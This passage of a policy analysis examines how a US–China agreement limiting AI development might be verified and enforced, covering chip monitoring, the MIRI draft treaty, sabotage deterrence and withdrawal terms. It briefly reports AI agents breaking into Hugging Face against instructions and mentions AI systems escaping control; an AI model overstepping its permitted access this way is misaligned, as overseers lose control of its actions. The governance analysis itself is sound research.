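| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles. Agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible, often with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Agreements almost never arise. |

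Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone", because states would need close inspections to catch a violator and have the most to lose by allowing them. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups. In 1962 American intelligence could locate the main Soviet space facilities, but the civilian and military programmes shared rockets and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both under a proposed missile freeze, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed in 1964. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for the arms deals that followed, but satellites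 are much more useful when missiles and space rockets look different.

Space technology moved the opposite way. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections, since early satellites did little and their purposes were fairly plain. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the US Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

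This evidence has weaknesses. The dead zone contains only five cases, and the one treaty signed there counts as support for the theory because it worked badly. States may also fail to limit a technology because they do not want to, as Vaynman and Volpe accept for early firearms and hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe present the two features as one influence among many.

Vaynman and Volpe are very pessimistic about agreements on AI. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code. They also expect AI to spread through armies and economies, so governments would refuse to show rivals the inner workings of systems on which so much else depends. They suggest managing what states do with AI, because other states can observe the effects of an action more easily than they can tell whether a state has a capability. They admit that other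 states could then respond only after the damage was done.

The understanding on human control of military decisions is a rule of this kind, but it would be unusually hard to check because observers cannot tell from a missile strike whether a person or a program approved it.

### Would counting chips help?

Vaynman and Volpe did not classify AI chips. They left out components such as microprocessors, and said that most of the technologies they excluded would count as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Applying their theory to a limit on chips or training compute therefore extends it, and the prediction depends on what the agreement forbids.

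If an agreement forbids only military AI, counting chips cannot show whether a state is complying, because the same chip can train a targeting system or a translation program. If it limits all large-scale training, inspectors have to find the chips, count them and learn whether anyone is using them for a training run above the limit, but they don't have to tell military from civilian uses. Such a limit would make AI more like warships, which spies could count from outside. Large data centres are also hard to hide, though a view from above does not show how many chips are inside.

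A general limit on training requires a much deeper agreement. Vaynman and Volpe assume that states want to limit weapons without limiting valuable civilian uses, but under a general limit states would give up some of those uses to make detection easier. Counting also doesn't solve the problem of disclosure, because data centres hold company secrets and may serve the armed forces.

A count of the chips on a state's own territory can miss computing power that the state rents abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. An agreement would face the same difficulty. It would also have to distinguish training from everyday use of finished models, because both can run on the same chips.

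Counting chips therefore moves AI partly out of the dead zone, as long as the most dangerous systems need many thousands of chips. If better methods let a small group of machines do the same work, AI returns to the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe's word "insurmountable" seems too strong for a limit on the largest training runs but about right for a ban on military AI.

### What each view predicts

Vaynman and Volpe's published forecast is specifically about AI. The predictions in the next table are inferences from the general theories about a future agreement that limits AI development.

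| View | Signing | Complying | Exploiting | Leaving | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realists | States accept limits that cost them little or preserve their lead | They comply until a decisive lead looks possible | The strongest state reads the definitions to suit itself | They leave when the balance of AI power shifts | The leader keeps a costly limit though it could safely pull further ahead |
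| Institutionalists | States exchange information first and add limits as monitoring improves | They comply if others can detect a violation and catch up | They hold back so that rivals will too | They stay while the deal brings information or other benefits | States break a well-monitored limit although rivals can respond in time |
| Domestic-politics liberals | Governments sign when public fear outweighs industry's objections | They comply where courts, the press or company staff can expose cheating | They exempt favoured companies | They leave after a change of government | Policy stays the same whoever governs and whatever companies and voters want |
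| Constructivists | Leaders sign once they share a belief that some AI development is wrong | They comply even when they could hide a violation | They seek readings that others will accept | They leave when beliefs change, and give reasons | Leaders who profess the norm drop it once it costs them something, and nobody objects |

So far, realists can explain American policy most easily. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be near the most the relationship could bear. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This resembles the problem of the rising state. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to refuse it, or to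 accept it now and leave once it is stronger. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about China's reluctance to discuss arms control before it reaches parity.

Institutionalists can point out that both governments chose to begin with information, which McGuire also thought useful. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a government that abandons it may also put tariff cuts at risk. But a new quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks on AI, and in September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

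The US government faces domestic pressure for a limit. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump's party suffered setbacks in that month's midterm elections, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University argued in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. A few weeks is too short a time to judge whether it has. Liberals who study domestic politics would also expect AI companies to resist a limit at least as hard as weapons laboratories have resisted arms control, because the companies have more civilian business to lose.

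Constructivists would notice that American and Chinese leaders both now say that humans must stay in control of AI. Wang and others like him resemble the norm entrepreneurs Finnemore and Sikkink described. But the shared phrase is still so vague that neither government has to give anything up by using it, and the two have not yet agreed on what to call the technology.

The incident channel could produce better evidence than any of these statements. If a model built in one country damaged a hospital network in the other and the victims could not trace it, realists would expect the responsible government to keep quiet, because a report would reveal an embarrassing failure and some of the model's capabilities. Institutionalists would expect a report if that government wanted the same warning in return, and constructivists would expect one if its officials had come to think silence was improper.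 Triolo said that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If each side reports only what the other already knows, the evidence will favor the realist view.

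## How limits on AI development could be verified and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need to find the other's chips, learn what they were computing and decide how to respond to violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in treaty language how this might work. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, for decades if necessary, because it thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. When they published a version of the draft in July 2026, they still saw no political will to adopt it.

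### The draft's limits

The draft's rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses.

| Training compute | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report in advance, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for retraining a model older than the agreement | A ban |

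These limits would end frontier training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5 × 10²⁶, 500 times the limit. Developers seldom publish such figures, so estimates for the newest models are less certain. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale. This would be a very deep agreement in the sense Downs and colleagues gave the word.

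Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

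Inspectors would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, so such monitoring is conceivable. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. The ban is also vaguer than a numerical limit, because officials would have to decide which research "materially" advances superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on checking such bans could help people evade them.

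Chips are easier to control than research. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so monitoring at the largest sites would have to be continuous.

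Governments can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, which would need separate monitoring.

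An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But each inspection would need consensus, so either power could block one on its own territory, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can protect themselves. Under the draft, both governments would receive all monitoring data and could gather their own intelligence, which partly makes up for this.

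### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, distinguishes two tasks for inspectors. They have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners claim, and that the state has no large stock of undeclared chips. The paper proposes six largely independent "layers" of checking.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
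|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate a site's total computing | The analysis is unsolved and needs computers both sides trust |
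| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Much depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other governments cannot easily check the evidence |

A determined state could defeat any one of these layers. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, at least one of the six would expose it 88 per cent of the time. The three layers that depend on people may fail together, though, because a government that can intimidate its engineers into silence can also coach them for interviews. If those three layers count as one, the figure falls to 76 per cent.

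*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a banned run. This is much easier for the runs the paper covers, which use thousands of chips for months, than for the draft's clusters of 16 chips.

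At the draft's assumed speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of its work to rule out a banned run. Over a year, the figure rises to about 99.7 per cent. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to check there, because a run of that size would occupy every chip for nearly four months. The draft sets a low limit for safety, which makes it harder to verify.

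Scher and Thiergart's most promising alternative is to restrict the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Running a finished language model requires little outside traffic, while training a large one across many such groups requires a great deal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar fixed groups and a looser version with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. The aim is to make banned training runs impractical, for example by slowing them 100-fold. A 100-day run would then take 27 years, though a threefold improvement in methods each year would cancel that slowdown in about four years.

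### What is ready now

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI weapons to remain limited even then. Both conclusions rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

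The main proposal has two parts. Each data centre would contain dedicated verification hardware, and the two sides would jointly check a separate data centre that both would trust. Inspectors could use the trusted centre to re-run a sample of the declared work and learn only whether it matched the register. If this worked, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But it requires a data centre that Washington and Beijing each believe the other has not tampered with, and nobody has built one.

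Some methods for verifying limits on AI development are becoming available. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a known cluster has computed, but does not cover undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, which look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

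Forecasts of when monitoring devices for AI chips will be ready have tended to move later. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms, and their best estimate was two to five more years. Until the mechanisms are ready, the draft agreement would keep inspectors on site and require operators to switch off any chips they could not monitor well enough.

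### Sanctions and chip export controls

The draft's milder penalties are trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, which would give those states a reason to join. Losing access to these chips could be a heavy penalty for a small country, but it would do less harm to China, which makes chips of its own, or to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

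The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with mixed results. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the draft's price for an H100, that sum would buy about 32,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly nine hours. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

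The US government was relaxing the controls at the same time. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed them again in July and then took 15 per cent of the revenue. On the day prosecutors announced the smuggling case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026, but tightened its rules on overseas data centres that November.

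Smuggling weakens export controls, but changes in policy may weaken them more. A government considering a violation would have to guess whether the penalty would outlast the next trade negotiation. Domestic-politics liberals can explain these changes better than realists, because a chipmaker with a large market to lose has a strong reason to lobby, while a state concerned with relative gains should not sell its rival the means to catch up. A realist might answer that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers.

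### Protective actions

If sanctions fail, or there is no time for them, the draft permits force. A member with credible evidence that any state, member or not, is developing superintelligence may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would end the attack, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

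Scher and colleagues base the case for striking a non-member's data centres on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty also cannot create duties for a state without its consent, so a non-member would have good grounds to call such a strike aggression.

The draft cites Iraq and Iran as precedents, and neither is encouraging. Iraq kept weapons inspectors out until 2002 after the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of 2025. The attacks therefore left outside governments knowing much less about both programmes. A data centre is an easier target than a buried enrichment plant, but copies of a finished model may survive elsewhere.

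### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may soon deter one another in this way without a treaty. It calls the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not try to build superintelligence because it would expect rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing. In the repeated game, such a threat would lower the chance that a violation gives a lasting lead.

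According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this deterrent requires red lines that rivals can monitor, and rivals with the ability and will to disrupt a project. It also requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to see the work and sabotage it. Deliberately keeping security between those two levels seems difficult. Governments may also take too long to develop the methods they need.

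*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, because each side then slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it warns that AI could make projects much harder to sabotage in secret. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that existing capabilities already make likely, and that states can manage it to avoid escalation. The nuclear comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act before the harm, on uncertain evidence about what a rival was training. Defenders can reply that a mistaken act of sabotage destroys a training run and not a city, which is a good answer if the sabotage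 is covert but a poor one if it involves missiles.

### Limits built into chips

A treaty could also make some violations technically difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes placing a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had done or prevent it from doing certain things.

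Neither bloc would trust a device designed by the other alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. As an example of what buyers might tolerate, they give a rise in cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished devices. Examining one in every 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

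The processors could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, they prove what each side is doing but don't block anything, so a government can abandon the deal immediately. In an agreement with built-in rules, they also block forbidden work, and the rules change only when all the major powers sign an update. A government that wants to leave then has to build up a new stock of unrestricted processors, which takes time and gives others a chance to react.

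Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules built into the chips. If one side openly defects from a verification-only deal, the other can start racing the same day, because its chips are unrestricted too. Under built-in rules, a state might secretly find a way around the restrictions. Once its rival noticed, the rival would still have to remove the restrictions from its own chips while the violator extended its lead. The violator could also refuse to sign an update that repaired the flaw.

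A simplified version of their model shows why the length of the lead matters. Suppose a state values keeping the present balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If the first state to defect wins with probability *w*, and the race causes a catastrophe with probability *d*, defecting is worth 1.5*w*(1 − *d*). The agreement holds if this is at most 1.

| Chance that the first defector wins (*w*) | Believed risk of catastrophe needed to deter it (*d*) |
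|---|---|
| 60% | None |
| 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 26% |

Aarne and Petrie's own calculation gives a similar result, in which a risk of about 10 per cent is enough when the defector has a 75 per cent chance of winning. The result depends heavily on how much leaders value winning. If winning is worth 3 instead of 1.5, the risk needed at the same odds rises to 56 per cent. A leader who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" may well value winning that highly.

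Aarne and Petrie make one exception, for cases where a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. Even a quick response would then come too late, so built-in rules would be safer. They did not find such a rapid gain plausible in 2025, but it would become more plausible if AI systems took over most AI research and progress accelerated sharply.

### AI that obeys treaties

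Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

AI may replace the people who would otherwise report a violation. If each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year. With 20 people and many AI agents, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Agents that refused to take part would restore some of the lost protection.

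A government would still have to prove that it was running the obedient version, which requires verifying what its data centres do. It could also train its agents to accept its own permissive reading of the treaty. Developers cannot yet reliably keep agents within their instructions, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What each view would make of these instruments

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the general theories.

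| Instrument | Realists | Institutionalists | Domestic-politics liberals | Constructivists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and chip monitoring | Enough only if no one can gain a decisive lead before rivals react | The most valuable tool, because it shortens the delay before a response | Works best where staff can speak freely | Makes false excuses harder to maintain |
| Sanctions and export controls | Strong states will use them on weak ones | Useful if the main suppliers act together | Companies will lobby to relax them | Work better if others think them fair |
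| Protective actions and sabotage | The only penalty likely to stop a serious violator | Risky, since they can end the flow of information | Depend on public support for the risk of war | Need wide acceptance, or they look like aggression |
| Limits built into chips | States will look for a secret way out | Reduce temptation but may slow the response | Bind the next government too | Enforce the rule without making anyone believe in it |
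| Treaty-obeying AI | Each state will keep a version that disobeys | Useful only if rivals can check it | A further check on leaders | Resembles an official who has absorbed the norm |

Managerialists would care more about the draft's dispute procedure, which requires an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If a company had broken the limit by accident, a quick explanation might prevent a needless attack. But the largest sites can finish a banned training run in an afternoon, long before the explanation is due.

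### Tests that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how well untested equipment would work, which governments could find out without signing a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for "red teams", groups of specialists who try to defeat a system so that its designers can fix it.

In one such pilot, a data centre could run both permitted and forbidden work while inspectors tried to tell which was which. The trial should measure false alarms as well as missed violations. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of sites each year, 2,000 honest sites in one country would produce 20 false alarms, enough to use up the draft's annual limit on inspections there. Friendly governments could test the search for undeclared chips by comparing factory and sales records with a physical count.

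Red teams could also test Aarne and Petrie's claim about built-in rules. Under secure conditions, two teams would separately try to defeat the restrictions on the same type of chip. The time between the first team's success and the second's would indicate how long a lead a secret violator might gain. If the second team usually succeeded within days of the first, built-in rules would lose their main disadvantage.

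Successful trials would also test whether governments accept deeper limits as monitoring improves, as institutionalists expect. If a method reliably caught violations and protected secrets in trials, and Washington and Beijing still refused to use it at ordinary civilian sites, realists could say the two governments had never wanted a limit. Liberals who emphasize domestic politics could reply that industry had blocked it. Records of lobbying would help decide between the two explanations.

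Nobody can safely test deterrence by sabotage in the real world, but officials could simulate a crisis in which, based on intelligence, there is only a 60 per cent chance that a rival has crossed a red line. Observers could record whether the officials attack, negotiate or wait. Such exercises are weak evidence because the players know that no one will actually retaliate.

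## Exceptions and withdrawal in AI agreements and drafts

No agreement in force limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. But governments have written security exceptions into binding rules on other aspects of AI, and researchers have drafted withdrawal terms for possible future limits.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan helped negotiate it, but China did not take part. It does not cover most security work (Council of Europe, 2024).

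| Activity | What the convention provides | What still limits the state |
|---|---|---|
| National defence | It does not apply | Other international law |
| Protecting national security | A party need not apply it | Human rights law and respect for democratic institutions |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | It does not apply, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | Domestic and human rights law |

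Once the convention is in force, a party could lawfully train a targeting system for its air force without telling the other parties. Its intelligence service could use AI to search phone records, as long as it obeyed the human rights treaties the state had joined. A company could build a model far more capable than today's, and the convention would hardly apply until the model was available for use.

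The Council of Europe (2024) adds in an explanatory report that the national security exception covers private contractors as well as public agencies. The convention still applies to ordinary police work and to dual-use systems whose intended use is unrelated to national security.

Unlike Article XXI of the GATT, this exception does not depend on what the state itself considers necessary. Other parties could use the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation to argue that a programme has no real link to national security. Those rules apply to any treaty, and *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, starts from them. But no court has automatic jurisdiction over such disputes, so in practice each state would decide for itself whether its programmes are exempt. The parties must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose,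 and their periodic reports need not cover exempt activities.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption". The European civil-society group ECNL (2023) had argued during the negotiations that such an exemption was unjustified. Older human rights treaties let governments restrict rights for national security, but only if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The term "blanket" fits the defence exclusion better than the national security clause, which at least repeats that human rights law applies.

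A party can withdraw at any time by giving notice, without giving a reason. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice arrived, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would take effect on 1 May.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027. Until it enters into force, a signatory has only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if the signatory makes clear that it will not join.

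### The EU AI Act

The EU plans to apply the convention to companies mainly through its AI Act of 2024, as the European Commission (2025) proposed. The Act does not cover AI systems that suppliers sell, or governments use, only for military, defence or national security. A security service could therefore use software that infers people's emotions, which the Act generally forbids employers to use on their staff. If the service lent the software to ordinary police, the Act would apply.

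In a joint blog post with the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, ECNL warns that governments could cite national security whenever they want to use intrusive AI. The EU's Court of Justice gives some protection because it can rule on whether a use is really exempt. A member state also cannot withdraw from the AI Act without leaving the EU. European governments accepted a strong court and a very difficult exit for AI rules that do not cover their armed forces. This fits the realist view that states bind themselves most firmly where their security is not at stake.

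### The withdrawal article of the superintelligence draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues targets systems that a government might want for its security. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers the agreement's fifteen articles and lists no general exemption for military work.

Article XV contains the usual supreme-interests clause but requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the NPT. Unlike the NPT, it does not require the withdrawing party to state which extraordinary events led it to leave.

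The departing state also has duties during the notice period that go beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. It must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train, retrain or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must also send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, or make them permanently inoperable. Covered clusters are those above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which includes practically every AI data centre in the country.

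Article XV lets a state leave the agreement but keeps it bound by the limits, to prevent breakout. A state that left and obeyed them would be worse off than a member, because members may go on running their existing models on monitored chips. At the speed the draft assumes, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the estimate for training Grok 4, in about 58 days. A state that kept its chips could finish such a run well within the notice period.

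If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, carries an earlier version from September 2025. It has the same grounds, notice period and duties, but a single international agency oversees the departure and approves where the chips go. In the later version, a technical body and members of the Executive Council oversee the departure, and the Council approves the destination. This puts American and Chinese officials directly in charge of a small country's disarmament. The change may have the opposite effect for the United States or China, because the Council acts by consensus and Article XV does not suspend a departing member's seat. Either power could therefore veto every destination proposed for its own chips. Its only lawful choice would then be to disable them, which it would least want to do.

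A state that wanted to build superintelligence, or feared that an outsider was about to, would almost certainly refuse these duties. A government might accept them if it objected only to the inspections, had few chips or expected to be attacked for refusing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT.

Article XV still has some value if a withdrawing state refuses to admit inspectors. The duties apply while the state is a party, so a refusal in the first weeks would be a violation, and the other parties could respond without waiting for the year to end. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article XV does so by keeping a former member subject to protective actions, though no treaty can override the UN Charter's limits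 on force.

These duties also give a state that plans to race a reason to cheat in secret instead of giving notice, and they may deter cautious states from joining. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to sign, the treaty was worth 3 in normal times, and there was a 20 per cent chance of a threat that would make the state leave. The state signs only if 0.8 × 3 is more than 0.2 times the loss from leaving, so that loss has to be below 12. The loss of every AI data centre could easily be greater than that.

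### When should limits end?

The draft agreement has no end date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties should relax a limit on training compute. He surveys the exit terms of eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT and the Paris climate agreement. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose, and the terms mostly cover states that want to leave before then. The survey has some minor errors, such as giving the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, but they do not affect this finding.

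Finke rates seven conditions for relaxing the limit. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have fallen, and a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
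| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

He recommends combining several of these. The agreement would run for five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

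The plan avoids a fight over the final terms before anyone knows enough to write them, and Fearon's model suggests that a short agreement is also easier to reach. But it postpones the hardest question, what the conditions should be, so they cannot yet be rated for accuracy or verifiability. A government that wants the limit to end can also reject every proposal and then refuse an extension.

Compliance weakens as a known end date approaches because states have less to lose by cheating, just as a government about to leave office does. The chance of an extension reduces this temptation. Finke warns that AI developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race.

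Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with only four months' notice, because he worries about members falling behind a state outside the agreement. If that state obtained enough chips, it could build a large data centre in about four months, the fastest time so far, and members would need to be free to respond. Scher and colleagues want a year in which to disarm the departing state.

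If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a weak precedent, because Japan ended it by giving notice, as its terms allowed. Finke also assumes that no one can switch off another party's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Schmidt estimates that leaving a treaty does little damage, which suggests that concern for reputation would not keep a state in the agreement if it expected a decisive lead.

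### From exception to exit

Suppose states A and B have joined an agreement that caps training compute but exempts cyber defence when a party's essential security requires it. Hackers shut down part of A's power grid. A claims the exception and announces that it will train a model above the cap to find and repair flaws in its software. The claim is hard to judge because the same model could also find flaws to attack.

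Realists would expect A to try the exception before leaving the agreement, because B stays bound while A trains its model. Institutionalists would expect A to keep the programme small and share some evidence, since B could then make the same claim. Liberals who study domestic politics would ask whether A's cyber agency or its AI companies had wanted the programme before the attack. Constructivists would expect A to describe the work as purely defensive, and then to find it harder to use the model openly for attacks. Managerialists would first check whether the two governments understood "defence" differently.

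B asks to inspect the programme, and A refuses because inspectors would see flaws it has not yet repaired. Suppose B initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the claim was a pretext. If an honest state would admit inspectors 60 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 10 per cent, the refusal raises B's suspicion to 49 per cent. If an honest state's need for secrecy meant it would admit them only 20 per cent of the time, B's suspicion rises only to 33 per cent. Institutionalists rely on inspections to separate honest claims from false ones, but this works poorly when every state has something to hide.

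Six months later, A gives notice of withdrawal, citing further attacks. Realists would suspect that the model had given A a lead, or that A now wanted more compute than the exception could plausibly cover. Institutionalists would treat the notice as a possible bargaining move, like North Korea's in 1993, and try to find out what A wanted in return for staying. Domestic-politics liberals would look for a new government or a shift in the ruling coalition. Constructivists would expect A to defend its exit in the same terms as its original claim. If an honest state would give notice 10 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 60 per cent, B's suspicion that A is dishonest rises to 85 per cent in the first case and 74 per cent in the second.

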